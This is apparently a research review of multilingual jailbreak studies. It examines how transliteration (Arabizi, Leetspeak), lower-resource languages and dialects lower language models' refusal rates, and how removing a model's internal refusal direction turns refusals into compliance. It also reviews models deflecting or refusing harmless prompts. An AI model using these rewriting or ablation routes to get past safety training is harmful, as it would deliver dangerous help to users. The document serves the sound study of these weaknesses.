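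These results count against two common explanations. Most of the models tested here could identify the meaning when asked, whereas Malik and colleagues attribute apparent safety outside English to a failure to understand. Harmful answers were also very rare, although we would expect them if safety training did not extend to the new script. Bin Safi concludes that the models can recover the meaning when asked but fail to do so when they reply normally. The user is still misunderstood, because the reply is about something else.

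### Decoding before answering

If the models fail because they reply without first working out the meaning, making them work it out should restore the refusals. Bin Safi tested this on five models and all three rewritings, with 50 requests for each of the fifteen combinations. The model first rewrote the request in its native script, then received its own version as a new request. For comparison, the model also received the correct native-script request, which shows how often it would refuse if its decoding were perfect.

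Refusals rose in eleven of the fifteen combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The table shows a selection. Similarity measures how closely the model's own decoding matches the correct text, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Model and written form | Refused as rewritten | Refused after decoding | Refused in native script | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, ITRANS | 34% | 86% | 100% | 0.85 |
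| Qwen3-4B, ITRANS | 14% | 44% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B, Leetspeak | 16% | 50% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Arabizi | 26% | 32% | 98% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arabizi | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Leetspeak | 74% | 42% | 98% | 0.54 |

For Gemma 3 4B on ITRANS, decoding closed 52 points (79%) of the 66-point gap between the rewritten and native-script rates. Better decoding generally closed more of the gap, with a correlation of 0.62 across the fifteen combinations. The ITRANS gains are good evidence that the model had not been working out what the requests meant, because explicit decoding was the only change.

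The results for Arabizi are much weaker. The largest gain was ten points, and two of the five models refused less often after decoding. One was Qwen3-4B, the model with the most striking gap between recovery and refusal. It could usually pick the right meaning from four options, but its own decoding was too inaccurate to help, so "recoverable" overstates what it can do without the options.

The decoding errors are a kind of partial comprehension. Bin Safi found that a model sometimes misread the harmful word in a request as a harmless Arabic phrase and answered the harmless version. Missing the harm is consistent with the hypothesis, but the answer was not dangerous, because the model also lost the topic of the request when it misread that word. Usable harm stayed at 2% or less after decoding.

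This may reflect the choice of AdvBench as much as the effect of partial comprehension. Many AdvBench requests name the harm outright. According to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 24 of the 520 ask for instructions for making a bomb. A model that misses the word "bomb" in such a request can't give dangerous instructions. A collection of openly harmful requests therefore includes few like the one about an ex's email, where a model can miss the harm and still know what to explain.

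### Inside the models, and beyond them

Bin Safi also tested whether the remaining refusals depended on the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activations whose removal can turn refusals into compliance. The direction came from requests in the native script. Removing it eliminated 45% to 100% of the Arabizi refusals in three Gemma models, while removing a random direction eliminated none. On Leetspeak, removing the refusal direction eliminated 29% of refusals in Gemma 2 9B and none in Llama 3.2 3B.

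Bin Safi interprets these as two regimes. When a model understands little of a rewritten form, most requests never trigger the usual refusal mechanism, though that mechanism does produce the few refusals that occur. When a model understands the form well, refusal depends on something the native direction does not capture. More safety training in the new form would help in the second regime but would not address the main problem in the first.

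The evidence for dividing the regimes by reading level is limited to only five combinations of model and script, with 17 to 46 refusals in each. All the combinations in the low-reading group are Gemma models on Arabizi, and both in the high-reading group are on Leetspeak, so the difference between the groups could come from the type of rewriting rather than from reading level. Gemma 3 27B fits the low-reading group particularly badly because it engaged with 88% of the Arabizi requests.

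The study's main experiment also stopped each reply after 96 tokens, or roughly 70 English words, which might cut off an answer before it became specific. But longer replies changed little. When Bin Safi allowed 256 tokens in a smaller test on five models, 11 of 750 replies to rewritten requests contained usable harm. The models' size is a more serious limitation. None had more than 27 billion parameters, and Bin Safi expects that larger models, which read rewritten text more fluently, may move into the high-reading regime.

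Results from other studies, including Claude Haiku 4.5's results in African languages, suggest that lost refusals are more dangerous in stronger models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* provides another example, from models that had already fetched an English web page containing direct help with the harmful task. When the request was in one of four lower-resource languages instead of English, harmful replies fell from 64% to 53% in the small models but rose from 47% to 61% in four commercial ones. The small models could summarise 10% to 48% of the requests in those languages, and the larger ones 60% to 95%. Off-topic replies therefore explain much of the lost refusal in small models, but probably less of it in the models most people use.

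### The trouble with keeping only the understood requests

Comparing refusals only on the requests that a model understood can create a difference where none exists, because the rewriting affects which requests the model understands. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the problem with a made-up trial of whether a civics class increases voting. Suppose researchers look only at students who have little interest in politics after the class. The students who took the class are then only those it failed to interest, while the students who did not take it also include some it would have interested. The two groups differ in ways that affect voting, so the class may seem to reduce turnout even if it does not. The resulting bias can be of any size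 and in either direction.

Suppose a model understands all of 100 harmful requests in standard English. Sixty name something alarming, and the model refuses 95% of them. The harm in the other forty depends on a subtle phrase, and the model refuses half of those, so its overall refusal rate is 77%. When the same requests are written in a dialect, it understands all sixty alarming ones but only ten of the subtle ones. If it refuses each kind as often as before, its refusal rate among understood requests is 89%. The dialect looks safer than standard English only because the model understands fewer of the subtle requests, which it refuses less often.

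Comparing the same requests in both forms removes this error. The seventy requests that the model understands in the dialect have a refusal rate of 89% in standard English too. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the general method, called principal stratification. It groups cases by what their intermediate state would be both with and without the treatment, then measures the effect within each group. Here, one group is the requests that the model would understand in both forms. Researchers can send a language model the same request in both forms, in separate conversations, and test comprehension of each, whereas in a medical trial they can't observe both states for one patient.

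In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, researchers translated either the instruction in a harmful request ("write a script") or the harmful content, and left the rest in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 5.3 percentage points more often when the instruction was translated than when the harmful content was, for both Spanish and Chinese. Among requests whose meaning the model recovered in both versions, the differences were 4.6 and 6.0 points. The researchers use this second comparison only as a check on their main result, because the restriction changes which requests are compared.

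The partial-comprehension hypothesis predicts the most harm when a model understands part of a request. A filter that keeps only fully understood requests discards those cases and could hide a real effect, even in a study that uses pairing. Researchers need to keep the partly understood requests and compare replies across levels of comprehension.

### A sound test

A test that separates misunderstanding from unsafe compliance could follow these steps:

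1. Write each harmful request in a standard form and in the form under study, and add a harmless request with similar wording in both. If the model also stops answering the harmless requests, it is probably misreading them, a check that *SpeechJBB* applied to speech. If it refuses them, unfamiliar writing alone may be causing some of its refusals.

2. Test recovery separately from the reply, and score the topic, the task and the intent of each request on their own. A multiple-choice test should include a harmless twin among the options. For the email question, that could be the same request with "because she asked me to" in place of "without her knowing", so that the model has to notice the intent to choose correctly.

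3. Sort every reply as a refusal, an on-topic answer, a deflection or unusable text, and record separately whether a refusal cites harm or difficulty with the language. Treat empty replies as missing data. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, counting ten of them as non-refusals would have inflated the main differences by 1.0 and 1.5 points.

4. Judge whether the on-topic answers contain usable harm, preferably with two judge models from companies whose models are not in the test. The choice of judge matters more here than for refusals. In the pilot for that same study, switching judges moved the rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4%.

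5. Have native speakers check that the requests keep their meaning and sound natural, and have them label a sample of the replies. Akinode and colleagues used three native speakers for each of six languages and found that their automatic judge agreed with people less often in languages with fewer resources. Bin Safi's two judge models agreed on whether a reply engaged with the request 99% of the time in English but only 77% of the time in Arabizi.

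6. Report the results for all requests first, and then show how usable harm varies with comprehension, comparing each request with its own standard version. Partial comprehension predicts that usable harm will be highest where the model recovers the topic and the task but misses the intent.

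## How safety changes with distance from English

Early translation studies compared languages that have plenty of training text with those that have little, called low-resource languages. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4's harmful replies rose from 1% in the first group to 35% in the second, while relevant replies fell from almost 100% to 80%. The paper's figures for individual low-resource languages average about 30% harmful and 74% relevant. The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant replies, so GPT-4 gave harmful answers to only about 22% of all the low-resource requests. Comparing two groups can't show whether the harmful rate peaks and then falls as languages get further from English. Later studies have used more languages and sorted the replies into more categories.

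### Eighteen languages in four tiers

Ifebi and colleagues built their benchmark, Minionese, from 385 harmful requests in AdvBench. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a harmless twin by replacing only the harmful phrase, so that a letter inciting violence became a letter encouraging peace. The researchers then used Google Translate to produce four versions of every pair in 18 languages:

- Standard translation puts the whole request into the target language.
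- Code-switching translates only the words that differ between the twins and leaves the rest in English.
- Transliteration translates the request and then changes its script, usually to Latin letters.
- Translationese takes the request into the target language, back into English and out again, which leaves it with the habits of machine translation.

The researchers grouped the languages into resource tiers and tested three small open models. The table shows the share of responses in each tier that they classed as refusals.

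| Tier | Languages | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | 31% | 50% | 31% |

All three models drop sharply between tiers 2 and 3, which the researchers interpret as a threshold in the refusal mechanism. But the percentages appear to count combinations of language and rewriting, not requests. Tier 3 has 16 such combinations, and 31% is 5 of 16; every other figure in the table also fits this reading. If so, each combination got a single label, and a modest change in a model's refusal rate could change that label. The paper classes 95% of Aya's results for tier 4 (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese) as complying, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that Aya failed to refuse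 only about 35% of tier 4 requests in standard translation.

Failure rates also vary widely within a tier. In standard translation, Llama failed to refuse 15% of the requests in Hindi, a tier 3 language, which is not far above its tier 1 average of 8%. Aya failed to refuse 95% of the requests in Swahili, also in tier 3, which is far above its tier 4 average. Where the drop appears therefore depends partly on which languages the researchers put in tier 3.

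A more serious problem is that Ifebi and colleagues counted any coherent reply that was not a refusal as a success for the attacker. Their filter removed replies that were in the wrong language, very short or full of invalid characters, but did not check relevance. Almost every reply passed, which the researchers took as confirmation that the safety failures were genuine. In their spot check, WildGuard, the classifier that identified refusals, matched human judgments on every reply, but a reply correctly classified as not a refusal may still be harmless.

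Ifebi and colleagues report a 100% failure rate for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba. Anyanwu and colleagues also saw no refusals from the same model in Yoruba, but their native speakers judged only 11% of its replies harmful. The two studies used different requests, but a gap that large suggests that most of the failures in the benchmark's lowest tier may be misunderstandings.

### Code-switching, transliteration and probes

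Failure rates varied less across tiers with code-switching than with standard translation. They were moderate to high in every tier, including 82% for Yoruba and 46% for Guaraní in Llama, and 62% and 42% in Aya. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that mixed text disrupts how a model identifies the language, though they did not test this. A simpler explanation may be that their method hides only the harmful phrase, so a model that cannot read Yoruba receives a harmless English request with a gap in it. Any attempt to answer then counts as a failure, even if the answer contains nothing dangerous.

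Transliteration produced some of the highest failure rates and also the lowest. Llama failed to refuse 97% of the Chinese requests and 99% of the Korean ones when they were written in Latin letters. Aya and Qwen had a failure rate of zero for French (which the researchers put into Cyrillic letters), Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba. The researchers conclude that vulnerability depends on a language's script, but they do not explain why these rates were zero.

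Qwen's zero failure rates on transliterated Gaelic and Yoruba are very odd. Both languages already use Latin letters, so transliteration should change little except the accents. Yet Qwen failed to refuse 90% of the Gaelic requests and 75% of the Yoruba ones before conversion, and none afterwards. Losing its tone marks could make Yoruba harder to read, but misreading would normally raise the failure rate on this measure. The comparisons with English are also inconsistent. The paper reports that Qwen's rate is 38 points below its English rate for transliterated Yoruba and 44 points below for Gaelic, although two rates of zero must be equally far from the same baseline. For Russian, whose Cyrillic script should have made it vulnerable, the rate is 48 points below. An error in the data or the scoring seems more likely than a real rise in refusals, so these results are poor evidence that Latin-script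 languages are safe.

Ifebi and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only a model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the probes scored at least 0.85 in tiers 1 to 3, even in languages where the models seldom refused. For Yoruba and Zulu, their scores fell close to 0.5 in the later layers. The researchers conclude that in tier 3 the models represent the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal, while in the least familiar languages the representation itself breaks down.

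If that is right, the most dangerous languages would be those in the middle, where a model detects the topic and some of the harm but still answers. However, the twins differ only in the harmful phrase, so a probe could score well by learning which words tend to appear in that phrase. High scores show that information about the harm is available, but not that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse.

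### When refusals become deflections

Across the 16 models that Akinode and colleagues tested, refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six African languages. Deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, while harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Deflections also increased on harmless requests, rising in Claude Haiku 4.5 from 12% in English to between 23% and 46% in the African languages, so most deflections are probably misunderstandings rather than tactful refusals.

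Native speakers also labelled five models' replies to 50 of the harmful requests. The last column of the table gives the harmful share of the replies that were not deflections.

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Deflected | Harmful, without deflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62% | 29% | 9% | 32% |
| Hausa | 43% | 48% | 10% | 53% |
| Chichewa | 36% | 42% | 22% | 53% |
| Yoruba | 27% | 34% | 39% | 56% |
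| Igbo | 27% | 22% | 51% | 45% |
| Amharic | 15% | 22% | 63% | 59% |

Harmful answers peak in Hausa and then decline as deflections increase, which looks like the curve that partial comprehension predicts. The decline seems to come from misunderstanding, because when the models engaged with a request, about half of their replies were harmful in every language but Swahili. The rise from Swahili to Hausa is harder to attribute to comprehension. The models refused far more often in Swahili, but they probably understood both languages about equally well, because they deflected equally rarely in both.

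A comparison of two Grok models suggests that better comprehension can increase both harmful answers and refusals. On Amharic requests about African settings, deflections fell from 50% in Grok 3 to 27% in Grok 4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. Akinode and colleagues suggest that the newer model understood and answered some requests that the older one had misread. Refusals rose by more than harmful answers did, so better comprehension also helped safety.

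Unfamiliar subject matter can reduce safety more than an unfamiliar language. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% of one set of English requests and to an average of 15% after translators put them into seven African languages. The rate was 23% when the requests stayed in English but had African settings. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 had lower rates in the same order. The comparison is not exact because the adapted requests contain more specific detail than the originals. Still, a study that only translates Western requests may miss much of the problem.

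*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to score ten models' replies to harmful and harmless requests in English and ten African languages, on criteria including safety and language quality. Llama 3.1 8B's safety score fell from 76 out of 100 in English to 32 in the African languages, and its language score fell from 74 to 8. GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 2 points for safety and 13 for language. Models whose language scores fell more also tended to lose more points for safety (a correlation of 0.87).

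They describe many of the poor replies as "incidental non-assistance", meaning that the model failed to help because its reply was garbled, incomplete or beside the point. A count of harmful answers would make such a model look safe, whereas the safety score can make it look less safe than it is. Llama's 32 does not mean that two-thirds of its replies were dangerous, because the score also reflects how well a model handles harmless requests. One judge gave both scores, so bad writing may also have lowered the safety score directly.

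### Harm and comprehension in the same models

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* measured comprehension as well as harm. Ten models received 296 harmful requests in seven languages, each with the address of an English web page that gave direct help with the task. Each model decided whether to fetch the page, then wrote a reply. In a separate test without the page, the model summarised the request in English, and a judge decided whether the summary correctly stated the request's goal.

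Harmful replies from the four smallest models fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. Misunderstanding seems to explain the fall, because failed answers rose while refusals barely changed. The fall was also limited to requests that the models did not understand, where the rate of harmful replies dropped from 63.8% in English to 53.7%. On requests they understood, the rate was 71.0%, close to the 67.9% for the same requests in English (leaving out requests for copyrighted text).

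However, these rates cover only requests where a model fetched the page. Declining to fetch it is also a safeguard, and the small models did so less often in the lower-resource languages, where they fetched the page for 92% of harmful requests, compared with 62% in English. Across all requests, the rate of harmful replies did not fall in any of the four languages, and it rose by 9 points in Swahili and 7 in Haitian Creole.

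The larger models showed no initial fall. Harmful replies rose in the four commercial models and in two models of 27 and 31 billion parameters (from 56.0% to 62.8%). In the commercial models, they rose both on requests the models did not understand (from 42.7% to 70.7%) and on requests they did (from 47.8% to 67.1%), and misunderstanding cannot explain the second increase.

How safety changes with distance from English varies widely between models. The table shows the share of replies that were harmful, with the share of requests understood in brackets.

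| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63% (100%) | 40% (96%) | 77% (100%) | 21% (100%) |
| Chinese | 67% (91%) | 30% (87%) | 68% (96%) | 49% (99%) |
| Hindi | 72% (85%) | 19% (85%) | 63% (67%) | 49% (98%) |
| Swahili | 74% (76%) | 11% (53%) | 59% (8%) | 62% (82%) |
| Haitian Creole | 77% (69%) | 23% (24%) | 49% (30%) | 38% (93%) |
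| Igbo | 71% (19%) | 24% (9%) | 56% (4%) | 77% (68%) |
| Lao | 61% (15%) | 30% (12%) | 50% (9%) | 43% (97%) |

In Llama 3.1 8B, harm follows the predicted curve closely, rising as comprehension falls from 100% to 69%, then declining in the two languages that the model barely understands. Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from the same family, shows the opposite pattern, with the least harm in Swahili, which it half understands. As comprehension falls, harm mostly falls in Qwen2.5 3B and mostly rises in Claude Sonnet 4.

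The peak in Llama 3.1 8B could easily be noise. Each of its figures comes from 54 to 79 replies, and only about a quarter of the requests for which the model fetched the page produced a reply the judge could score. The design also makes a peak harder to see in any model, because the page supplies the harmful content in English. Qwen2.5 3B understood 4% of the Igbo requests, yet 56% of its replies to them were harmful. Without the page, a model that understood so little would probably have produced nothing dangerous.

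In the summary test, models also had to label each request harmful or safe, which gives some evidence on whether they recover a request's goal but miss the harm. When the small models recovered the goal, they labeled 67% of the requests harmful in English, 60% in Haitian Creole and 58% in Swahili. In Igbo, where they recovered only 10% of the goals, they labeled 72% of those requests harmful. They therefore recognized harm least often in the two languages they understood about half the time, as the partial comprehension hypothesis predicts. However, the dip is small, and the set of recovered requests differs between languages. The two mid-sized models didn't show this pattern, and their lowest rate was in Chinese, which they understood almost perfectly.

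### Models that fail most often in English

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here the test-takers are 61 configurations of commercial models, where one model at several randomness settings counts several times. The questions are 315 harmful requests in ten languages, each asked ten times. The chance of a safe reply is

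P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the logistic curve. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. On the other side, β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the added difficulty of that request in that language. The remaining term, α, sets how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

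A large τ means a model handles a particular request worse in one language than it usually handles requests in that language. After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, the researchers found that 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27% and did not rise or fall consistently with the amount of training text. Translation errors caused some of the largest gaps (one translator turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car"), but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

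Overall failure rates also did not rise steadily with distance from English. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave unsafe replies most often in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. On a second set of requests, the same was true of 22 of 53 configurations, including eight from GPT and eight from Grok. Many configurations are the same model at different settings, so 22 overstates how common the pattern is, but the pattern appears in several companies' models and in both datasets.

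Replies to the same request also varied more between attempts in low-resource languages. The main experiments on tool use, African languages and the four tiers collected only one reply per request, so their figures are probably least reliable for these languages, where comprehension matters most.

### Newer models and government tests

Newer models have a smaller gap between English and African languages. In the tests by Akinode and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers 5.8% of the time in English and 9.3% in the African languages. The rate rose from 9.4% to 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and fell from 10.9% to 7.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Some newer models still had trouble understanding the requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers about 2% of the time in both English and the African languages, but its deflections rose from 22% to 44%. The automatic judge matched the native speakers' labels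 on only 65% of the replies they checked, so a difference of a point or two means little.

Azime and colleagues tested still newer models. In the African languages, Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 5 points of safety and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 2. Luna's judge came from the same company as Luna and may have favoured it. Neither group tested the strongest models of late 2026, so small gaps in earlier models are only indirect evidence about them.

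In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere jointly tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. Native speakers checked the replies. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, including in Mandarin and Japanese, but the rate of acceptable replies stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English rate.

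An acceptable reply had to be both safe and relevant, so misunderstandings also lowered the score. Invented or garbled text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, which suggests that part of the gap arose because the models understood less. In several languages, including Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then partial instructions. A count of refusals could classify such a reply as a refusal or as compliance.

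### Resource tiers and comprehension

The amount of text available in a language is a poor guide to how well a model understands it. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* classes Igbo, Lao, Swahili and Haitian Creole as lower-resource, yet Llama 3.1 8B understood 15% of the requests in Lao and 76% in Swahili. The order was different for the commercial models, which understood 95% in Lao and 74% in Igbo. Averaging over such a group combines languages a model understands poorly with languages it understands well, which can flatten a peak in unsafe responses at partial comprehension or create one.

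Tiers also don't account for how people write a language. Chinese is a high-resource language, but when the researchers wrote the Chinese requests in Pinyin, its Latin spelling, the commercial models fetched the page for 74% of the harmful requests, up from 44%. Ivanova's comparison of Belarusian and Tajik suggested that relatedness to a larger language can matter too.

Despite these weaknesses, the data show that a steady rise in harm with distance from English is not a general rule. Some small models become less harmful as they understand less, and some commercial models are most harmful in English. Misunderstanding explains much of the pattern in small models but not the extra harm in commercial ones. Harm may still peak at some middle distance from English, but most of the evidence for the rise comes from different models than the evidence for the fall. In weaker models, poor comprehension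 limits harm in the least familiar languages, while stronger models can do more harm in languages they understand fairly well.

For the strongest models, the increase may not be due to partial comprehension. Claude Sonnet 4 understood 99% of the Chinese requests, yet its rate of harmful replies rose from 21% in English to 49% in Chinese. It may have missed some cues to intent even when it could summarize the goal, or its safety training may have worked less well in Chinese.

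## Dialects and closely related languages

A model trained on plenty of Russian can probably read a good deal of Belarusian, and this can affect safety in two opposite ways. The model's safety behaviour in Russian may carry over to Belarusian along with the vocabulary, so that it refuses the same requests in both. Or the model may understand just enough Belarusian to answer harmful requests, but refuse them only in the languages where developers trained it to. The partial comprehension hypothesis predicts the second outcome.

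If safety carries over with comprehension, models should be almost as safe on the varieties closest to the standard language as on the standard language itself. If only comprehension carries over, these varieties should be among the least safe, because the model can still give useful help with harmful requests. Most studies of dialects record how models reply but not how much the models understand, so they provide better evidence of how much safety carries over than of why some is lost.

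### Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir

Ivanova's comparison of Belarusian and Tajik tested Qwen2.5-14B. The study also covered Yoruba and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia with many Russian loanwords. Google's translation service produced the Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir requests, and Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. In the table, resource class runs from 0 to 5, where 5 means the most data.

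| Language | Resource class | Not refused | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The separation score measures how cleanly harmful and harmless requests form two clusters in the model's internal activations. A score of 1 would mean tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means the clusters overlap.

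Belarusian kept much of the protection and Tajik almost none. Tajik's Cyrillic script may have prevented safety training from carrying over from Persian, but the refusals also follow the resource classes exactly, so Belarusian may be safer simply because the model was trained on more of it. Ivanova gives no results for Russian or Persian, so it is unclear how much safety Belarusian and Tajik could have inherited from them. Writing the same Tajik requests in Persian's script would show how much of the gap comes from the script.

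Changing the refusal direction inside the model gives stronger evidence that Belarusian shares English's safety behaviour. When Ivanova removed the direction found with English requests, the share of Belarusian requests that the model did not refuse rose from about 25% to almost 100%. Adding the direction instead lowered the share to 1%. Refusals in the two languages therefore seem to depend on the same mechanism. Adding it had a weaker effect in the other two languages, lowering the share from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

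In Ivanova's study, removing the direction found with Tajik requests raised the share of requests not refused from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. This suggests that the Tajik direction does affect refusals, although Ivanova concludes that neither it nor the Bashkir direction has a reliable effect in any language. The model's activations for Tajik requests must therefore contain some of the information that drives refusals in other languages, even though the model rarely refuses in Tajik.

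These results come from one model, and other models may have been trained on more or less text in each language. The main measure also counts only whether the model refused, not whether its reply was harmful. In Belarusian, the classifier that scored the replies judged about 16% of them harmful, so roughly a third of the non-refusals were harmless. That share could well be larger in Tajik and Bashkir if the model understood those languages less well.

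Anyanwu and colleagues found that models that refused more gave fewer harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.97 in Nigerian Pidgin and −0.84 in English. The correlation was only −0.41 in Yoruba, which several of the models could barely process. This suggests that counting refusals is a fairly good way to measure safety in a variety that models understand, such as Pidgin and perhaps Belarusian, but probably not in Tajik.

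### Arabic and Chinese varieties

Arabic dialects share a script and much of their vocabulary with Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. For *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 24,051 prompts in the standard language and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. The researchers sent 500 of these prompts to seven models and had GPT-5.2 judge the replies. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

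The true rates of unsafe replies are probably higher, because the judge, GPT-5.2, tended to miss them. A person relabelled 242 of the replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 77.7% of them, a kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The results also do not separate the dialects from the standard language, which supplied about half of the dataset, so a model could be noticeably less safe in Moroccan Arabic without much effect on its overall figure.

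For *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) collected 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to translate each one into five dialects, so the same requests could be compared directly. The table shows the percentage of replies that the judge considered unsafe or borderline, averaged over eleven kinds of harm, for three models built for Arabic.

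| Model | Standard | Saudi | Egyptian | Syrian | Lebanese | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 (7B) | 7.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Fanar 2 (27B) | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 12.5 |
| Karnak 1 (41B) | 21.5 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 25.9 |

On average, the rate of unsafe responses was 3.9 percentage points higher in dialect than in standard Arabic for Karnak, and 1.5 points higher for Fanar. ALLaM's average fell by 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Qwen 3.8 27B, a general multilingual model, was much safer than any of them in standard Arabic, at 1.3%, but its rate rose to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. These changes are small compared with the fall in refusals that Bin Safi found when Arabic was written in Latin letters, though that study used weaker models and a different measure.

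Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the increases, because a model that misunderstood a request would seldom produce the harmful content requested. The models seem to have been slightly less safe on text they could understand, but there is little sign that safety declines steadily with distance from the standard language. Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that Moroccan differs most in vocabulary, and ALLaM and Qwen 3.8 were least safe on it, but Fanar and Karnak were least safe on Lebanese.

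Unsafe reply rates changed more for some kinds of harm than they did on average. Qwen 3.8's rate for requests involving intellectual property, such as copyright infringement, rose from 3.0% in standard Arabic to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects. That increase alone raises the model's average by 1.3 to 2.7 points. ALLaM's rate for the same category also rose in every dialect, while its rate for weapons of mass destruction fell from 19.5% to an average of 11.4% across the dialects.

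This is roughly what partial comprehension would predict, since a request to copy a protected work can look much like an ordinary writing task. Karnak does not fit that prediction. Its rate of unsafe replies rose from 42.9% to between 50.2% and 59.3% on weapons but stayed near 63% on intellectual property. The intellectual property rate had less room to rise because it was already so high, but the weapons result suggests that dialect can weaken safety even when the topic is plainly dangerous.

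The choice of judge changes the rates far more than dialect does. Fanar 2 gave unsafe replies to 1.0% of the prompts in the first study and 9.2% in the second, or 4.2% without the borderline cases, but the studies used different prompts and different judges. Abdelnasser and colleagues had people label 1,440 replies. Their main judge, Qwen3Guard, flagged 89% of the replies that people labelled unsafe, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 23% and PolyGuard 7%. With PolyGuard as the judge, Karnak would have appeared the safest of the three Arabic models.

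Judging errors probably do not explain the differences between dialects. About 98% of the labelled replies were in standard Arabic whatever the dialect of the prompt, so the judge was assessing much the same kind of text for every dialect. The translations are a greater concern because native speakers checked only 120 of them, all in Egyptian Arabic. If Gemini's translations stayed too close to standard Arabic, the study will have underestimated the effect of real dialect.

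In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, Xu (2026) tested 50 harmful requests translated directly into Chinese dialects. Attack success rates were 0% to 8%, about the same as in English and Mandarin, so dialect alone made little difference.

### Refusals of harmless prompts in English dialects

English dialects should be the clearest case of a near-distribution input. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that using African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, reduced the probability of refusal to nearly zero, which it calls a "dialect jailbreak". This is the most striking result about English dialects, but it does not concern harmful requests.

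The prompts came from a dataset of sentence openings taken from Wikipedia, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", which the model had to complete. Only the instruction to write a short reply was in dialect, and the opening stayed in standard English. The topics (gender, race, religion and politics) are sensitive, but completing an encyclopedia sentence about them is harmless, so a model that refuses fewer of these prompts is working better.

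Most of the "refusals" were not safety decisions either. Haq and Saldías counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "please provide" and "I don't understand". Of the 1,743 replies that matched, only 38 explicitly declined on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. All 1,743 came from Gemma 3 12B, and the other model, Qwen3-VL-8B, never refused.

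The near-zero figures come from a statistical model and are quite different from the raw counts. Out of roughly 2,200 prompts in each condition, Gemma gave evasive replies to 116 with the instruction in African American English, slightly more than the 95 in standard English, and to only 16 in Singlish. The largest number, 630, came from prompts in standard English with a line stating that the user was a Black man. The reported fall in refusals for African American English therefore comes mostly from leaving out that line.

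Singlish reduced evasions compared with standard English, but each dialect had only one wording of the instruction, and the Singlish version may have made the task clearer. Haq and Saldías also found that replies to dialect prompts were less guarded. In one example, a vague reference to a politician's "legal trouble" became a statement that he had gone to prison. But the average change in tone was very small, and the blunter reply was also more informative.

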